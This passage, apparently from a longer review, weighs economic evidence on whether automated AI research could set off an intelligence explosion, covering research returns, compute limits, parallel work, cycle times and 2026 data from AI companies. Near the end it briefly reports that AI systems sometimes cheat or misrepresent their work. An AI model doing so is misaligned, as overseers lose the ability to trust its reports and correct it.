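To allow for uncertainty, they draw r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is one third of their median of 1.2 to three times it. About 60% of that range lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale, so their roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates at first follows from the median and width they chose.

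In 57% of their simulations, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in 18% at least ten years do, which they round to about 60% and 20%. A "year of progress" is the amount that software and computing power together produce in a year at recent rates. Since they credit software with half of recent progress, three such years require six years' worth of software gains, or 24 doublings.

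At a steady 11 days each, 24 doublings would take about nine months. With the median values for every parameter, the rule gives about ten months. The three-year result therefore depends more on the initial speed-up than on whether r starts above or below 1. Ten years of progress in one year, by contrast, needs a long period of acceleration and limits that are still far off.

### Counting computing power as an input

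Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that all these estimates rely on limited data. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which came from computer vision. Counting staff at AI companies misses academic work. If academic research grew more slowly than company research, as they suspect, including it would raise r. For output, researchers often have only an average rate of progress, which hides any recent acceleration from reasoning models.

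They also tried a measure that avoids counting papers. It treats research at OpenAI since late 2022 as a product of two inputs, labour and computing power, which have grown together. Their growth rates, in natural-log units, are:

- software efficiency: 1.1 a year, or about a tripling
- computing power: 1.3 a year, or about 3.7-fold
- research staff: 0.85 a year, or about 2.3-fold

To weight the inputs, they used compute's share of the research budget. OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, which gives 59%. Adjustments for staff who do not do research, for pay in shares and for other research costs raise the figure to about 75%, and they took the average, 0.67. The returns to research are then:

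r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The estimate of 0.96 is the return when both inputs grow. In a software intelligence explosion only labour grows, and labour has a weight of one third, so the return that has to exceed 1 is 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.3. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already includes a discount for labour's weight, so it should be compared with 0.3. Ho and Whitfill also multiply their estimates from paper counts by labour's weight, which brings all the central values below 1. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to about 0.6, though the top of its range stays just above 1.

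The result also depends on how fast software improves. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that software efficiency now improves closer to 10-fold a year than 3-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. He expects this to raise estimates of r several-fold, but the growth-rate formula only roughly doubles them if research inputs grew as before. The table shows Ho and Whitfill's final figure recalculated with the faster rate, and with the equal weights that Davidson and Houlden use.

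| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Compute's weight 0.67 | Compute's weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 10-fold | 0.7 | 1.1 |

None of these figures includes Davidson and Houlden's adjustment for capability. If a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of AI labour, every figure in the table doubles, and only the top-left entry stays clearly below 1. Ho and Whitfill leave this question open because there is little evidence on how much extra intelligence adds to research.

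Another correction, by contrast, would lower the estimated returns. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model to see where past efficiency gains came from. Most came from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. Some of the gains credited to research may therefore come from spending more on training, and those gains would stop if computing power stayed fixed. The size of this effect is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at small scales and extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did, but does not rule it out.

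Ho and Whitfill think more analysis of existing data will add little. They propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers.

### Does greater efficiency mean greater intelligence?

The basic feedback equation includes only the amount of AI labour, so it has the hard-to-believe implication that enough copies of a weak system could replace a strong one. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably change little.

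Tadepalli therefore separates capability from efficiency. His model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of computing power. The tasks depend on one another, so progress on some cannot fully make up for a lack of progress on the rest.

Growth in the model becomes explosive only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit growth. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour does not grow.

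Tadepalli's definitions differ from everyday usage. An AI that writes better code for the same cost counts as more efficient, not more capable, because it could already do the task. Within a task, he still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. An AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue would also count only as an efficiency gain. So the model does not determine how much greater intelligence is worth, but in it, cheap labour on some tasks can't substitute for the ability to do others.

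He calculates a separate return for each. For efficiency, he divides growth of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86, which gives 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he uses the length of task that AI can complete half the time, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He removes the part of this growth due to greater computing power and assumes that each doubling automates about 60% of the work left to people, which gives a return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

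Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. His model also leaves out the compute used for experiments. Weighting compute as Ho and Whitfill do would cut the return on efficiency from 1.07 to about 0.3.

Efficiency has a lower return than capability in 80% of the simulations, so the rate at which software efficiency improves still matters most, even when capability is counted separately. Tadepalli's source estimates of that rate range from 0.09 a year, for training improvements that do not depend on scale, to 1.17, for the falling cost of running open models at a fixed test score. Dividing these by the growth in staff gives returns from about 0.1 to 1.4.

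## How the finding is cited for and against an intelligence explosion

Both sides of the argument about an intelligence explosion start from the identity that growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers. Sceptics emphasise that research productivity fell, so harder problems could offset the effect of even a huge supply of AI researchers. Proponents point out that growth continued anyway because the number of researchers multiplied, and they argue that AI could multiply it much faster.

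Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite the 2020 paper both for and against an explosion. They cite its finding of diminishing returns as a force against one. They also use it to contrast the US research workforce, which took seven decades to grow 100-fold, with a fully automated one, which would grow that much within months or years at the current pace of efficiency gains. The contrast is larger at the 4.3% annual growth that Bloom and colleagues report for the whole economy, a rate at which 100-fold growth would take nearly eleven decades.

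### The sceptics' case

*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, cites the paper as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. The share of inventors in the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, but productivity growth lagged, which implies that each inventor was adding less.

The futurist Ramez Naam applies the idea to AI research itself in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). One section is headed "Progress Gets Harder; Ideas Get Harder to Find", but his main figure comes from a model of AI's own feedback loop, which he estimates would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the reasoning: AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, each gain in capability brings a smaller speed-up than the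 last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money.

On a scale where 1 is enough to sustain the loop, Naam's estimate puts today's loop at 0.1 to 0.2. The loop could be that weak because research has poor returns or because people still do most of the work. For example, if β for software is 1 and AI does 15% of the research, the loop has a strength of 0.15, and full automation would raise it to 1. Naam's conclusion also covers fully autonomous self-improvement, so it holds only if the returns themselves are poor.

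The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas come closer to testing that. As Smith reports, they find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it takes more resources than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That would put β above zero, which most models that predict an explosion already assume. The sceptics therefore also have to show that β is larger than λ for AI software, or that something other than a shortage of researchers holds progress back, and the 2020 paper shows neither.

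### The proponents' case

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They write that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI cognitive labour rivals human cognitive labour, the combined total will grow at close to the AI rate.

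The economy-wide β gives a rough idea of how much research effort it would take to fit a century of ordinary progress into a decade. At that β, effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth steady, so a century of progress needs nearly eight doublings, or a 200-fold increase. Research also has to run ten times as fast from the start, which takes ten times the effort if λ is 1. By the end of the decade, effort would be about 2,000 times today's level. If AI labour first matched human research effort and then grew tenfold a year, it would pass that level in under three and a half years. With λ at 0.5, it would take about one year longer.

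Even a β of 3.1 is compatible with a century of progress in a decade. This scenario doesn't require r to exceed 1, because much of the growth in AI labour comes from buying more chips. But it requires AI labour to substitute for everything that Bloom and colleagues counted as research effort, including laboratories, equipment and materials, and AI would multiply only the thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would speed up less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

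They also point out that copies of an AI researcher are as able as the original, whereas a growing human profession may have to recruit less able people. This advantage is real, but adjusting the 2020 paper's figures for it would change them little, because they are based on research spending divided by the wage, which already allows for less able recruits.

Another argument is that AI might find ideas that human researchers have missed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, compares AI research to mathematics, where AI systems made rapid gains through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. In both subjects, a system can check its answers and practise thousands of times. Finding missed ideas would raise α, the constant in the idea production function that sets how much a given effort achieves, and progress would jump. β would still determine what happened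 after the jump, unless AI also changed how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find.

Proponents therefore also have to assume that AI can replace human researchers, and that either computing power will keep growing or r for software exceeds 1. To support the claim that r exceeds 1, Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and there were no other obstacles, Chan and colleagues calculate, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Ho and Whitfill also multiply these estimates by labour's share of research inputs, which brings all the central values below 1. Chan and colleagues leave out this adjustment and treat computing power as a separate obstacle, so their calculation holds only if that obstacle turns out to be small.

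Both sides also apply the equation far outside the range of the data behind it. Ho and Whitfill warn that economists wrote it for an economy in which researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, the research workforce would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a substitution parameter, ρ. Let L be research labour and C experiment compute, both measured relative to today and equally important at the start. Research effort is then:

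effort = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

More labour always increases effort when ρ = 0, though with diminishing returns. If ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits how far effort can rise. For example, if ρ is −0.4 and C stays at 1 while L grows without limit, effort cannot exceed 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times today's level.

| Increase in research labour | Effort at ρ = 0 | Effort at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
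| 10-fold | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 100-fold | 10 times | 3.9 times |
| 1,000-fold | 32 times | 4.9 times |
| unlimited | unlimited | 5.7 times |

Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. At ρ = −0.4, that 1,000-fold increase would make progress about five times as fast. Progress would then slow down, because research effort could hardly rise further while ideas kept getting harder to find. With λ at 0.6, the maximum speed of progress falls to 2.8 times today's.

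Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour replaces compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), from how the companies' mix of research compute and staff changed with the relative prices of the two. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can make up for a lack of compute without limit. A ρ of −0.4 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7.

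When Whitfill and Wu measured compute as raw processing, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, which implies that fixed compute would put no ceiling on what extra labour could achieve. When they measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing unless compute grows too. Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second estimate. Neither is secure, because they had to guess many of the inputs and assumed that every company divided its compute between research and training in the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

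The disagreement depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. If they can, better software lets the same chips support more experiments as well as more AI labour. Both inputs then grow together, and a ρ below zero no longer imposes a ceiling. If useful experiments have to be as large as the latest models, a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of them, however efficient the software is. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments and might learn to do it better.

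Some forecasts assume from the start whether a software-only singularity is possible. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, rule it out by modelling algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute. They built their model to explain why AI's abilities and its computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. AI did little of the research in those years, so the data don't rule out a different pattern once research is automated.

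### Limits on parallel work

The parallel-work exponent, λ, accounts for duplicated effort, but it still lets progress become arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. He points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence.

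Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can usefully run at once. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology", meaning the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. The number of researchers matters only up to that ceiling. Assuming that r is otherwise high enough for an explosion, there are three cases:

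- The ceiling rises at least as fast as the research workforce. The usual prediction of an explosion survives.
- It rises faster than the technology being improved but more slowly than the workforce. The explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- It rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may make growth faster, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Historical data can't show whether an explosion would follow in that second case, because the number of human researchers has probably seldom grown fast enough to reach the ceiling.

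AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling sharply, but only once. He also lists ways AI could speed up research without adding more researchers, such as by becoming more intelligent or, eventually, more varied in its thinking than a human team. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam also questions the value of numbers alone, disputing that large groups of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains.

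Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, and recording when extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work. The experiment would separate limits on parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which is not possible with Bloom and colleagues' long-run data.

### The time each improvement takes

In the feedback equation, every improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, improvements take time because someone has to design, train and deploy the next system. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach a singularity.

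Each cycle adds a finite amount to the technology, so a singularity requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time. This is impossible if every cycle takes at least a week, however large the gains. Cycle times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Cycles of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, meet this condition because they add up to two years. Cycles of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so they cannot produce a singularity.

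Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a minimum. He sketches an explosion in which growth accelerates while AI shortens generation times, becomes exponential at a much faster rate once they reach that minimum, and finally levels off.

A minimum delay between improvements removes the singularity but may make little practical difference. With β = 0.2 and a first doubling that takes a year, the smooth equation reaches infinity after about two years and four months. If improvements arrive only every three months, the same equation gives about a 7-fold gain after two and a quarter years, nearly 60-fold after three and about 3,000-fold after three and a half, so the delay postpones enormous growth by only about a year. A minimum cycle of several years would matter far more, which is one reason an explosion driven by software looks faster than one that needs new chip factories.

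Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. Developers could shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how far that can go. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times. He also warns that a limited period of rising growth rates isn't enough to tell whether a singularity lies ahead.

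### Weak links in the wider economy

Charles Jones, a co-author of the 2020 paper, and Christopher Tonetti study a further obstacle in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They model an economy in which tasks depend on one another, so the slowest-improving tasks, or "weak links," limit overall output. In their simulations, automating both production and research makes growth accelerate, but slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would be without the acceleration.

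Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and machines become infinitely productive at half of the tasks, measured by value. Output only doubles, because the other half still takes as much work as before. If the share is 90%, output rises tenfold. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, so the forecast depends heavily on how soon AI can do them.

Weak links could delay the effects of AI on the economy without preventing a software intelligence explosion, since AI companies do most of their research on computers. But weak links would also slow that research if some essential part of it still needed people. Davidson and colleagues' network model produces an explosion despite such bottlenecks when automation spreads quickly enough, but Chan and colleagues point out that there are no good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow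 the rest.

### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

AI now does a large share of the work in AI research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures help estimate how much of the research is automated, but they can't be used to estimate r because they don't show how much progress the extra work produced.

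The most detailed evidence on progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident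 that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI has raised the pace of progress by roughly 70%.

A speed-up of this size could occur with r above or below 1, because any sudden increase in research effort speeds up progress for a while, even if ideas quickly become harder to find. To estimate r, METR would need to know how much total research effort had grown, counting AI labour and experiment compute, and how much of the gain in benchmark scores came from better software. Progress that kept accelerating while computing power stayed the same would be stronger evidence that r is above 1.

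METR saw no clear bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, and this finding bears more directly on r. Mowshowitz (2026) gives it great weight in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Salvaggio (2026) draws attention to the timing, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Outsiders can partly check the benchmark trend, but they must take the finding about bottlenecks largely on trust.

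Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested four measures of capability and found that progress on three had sped up relative to a steady trend from 2023, apparently because of reasoning models. Two straight lines, the second steeper, fitted those three measures best. This suggests a single change of pace, whereas a feedback loop with r above 1 would make the line bend upwards continuously.

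AI also can't yet replace human researchers on every task. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, so people have to step in. AI already beats experts on other tasks, including one research problem in AI safety. These results don't measure r, but they suggest that AI's share of the code may overstate its share of the research. If people still have to do some essential part of the research, the number of people available could limit how fast the loop runs.
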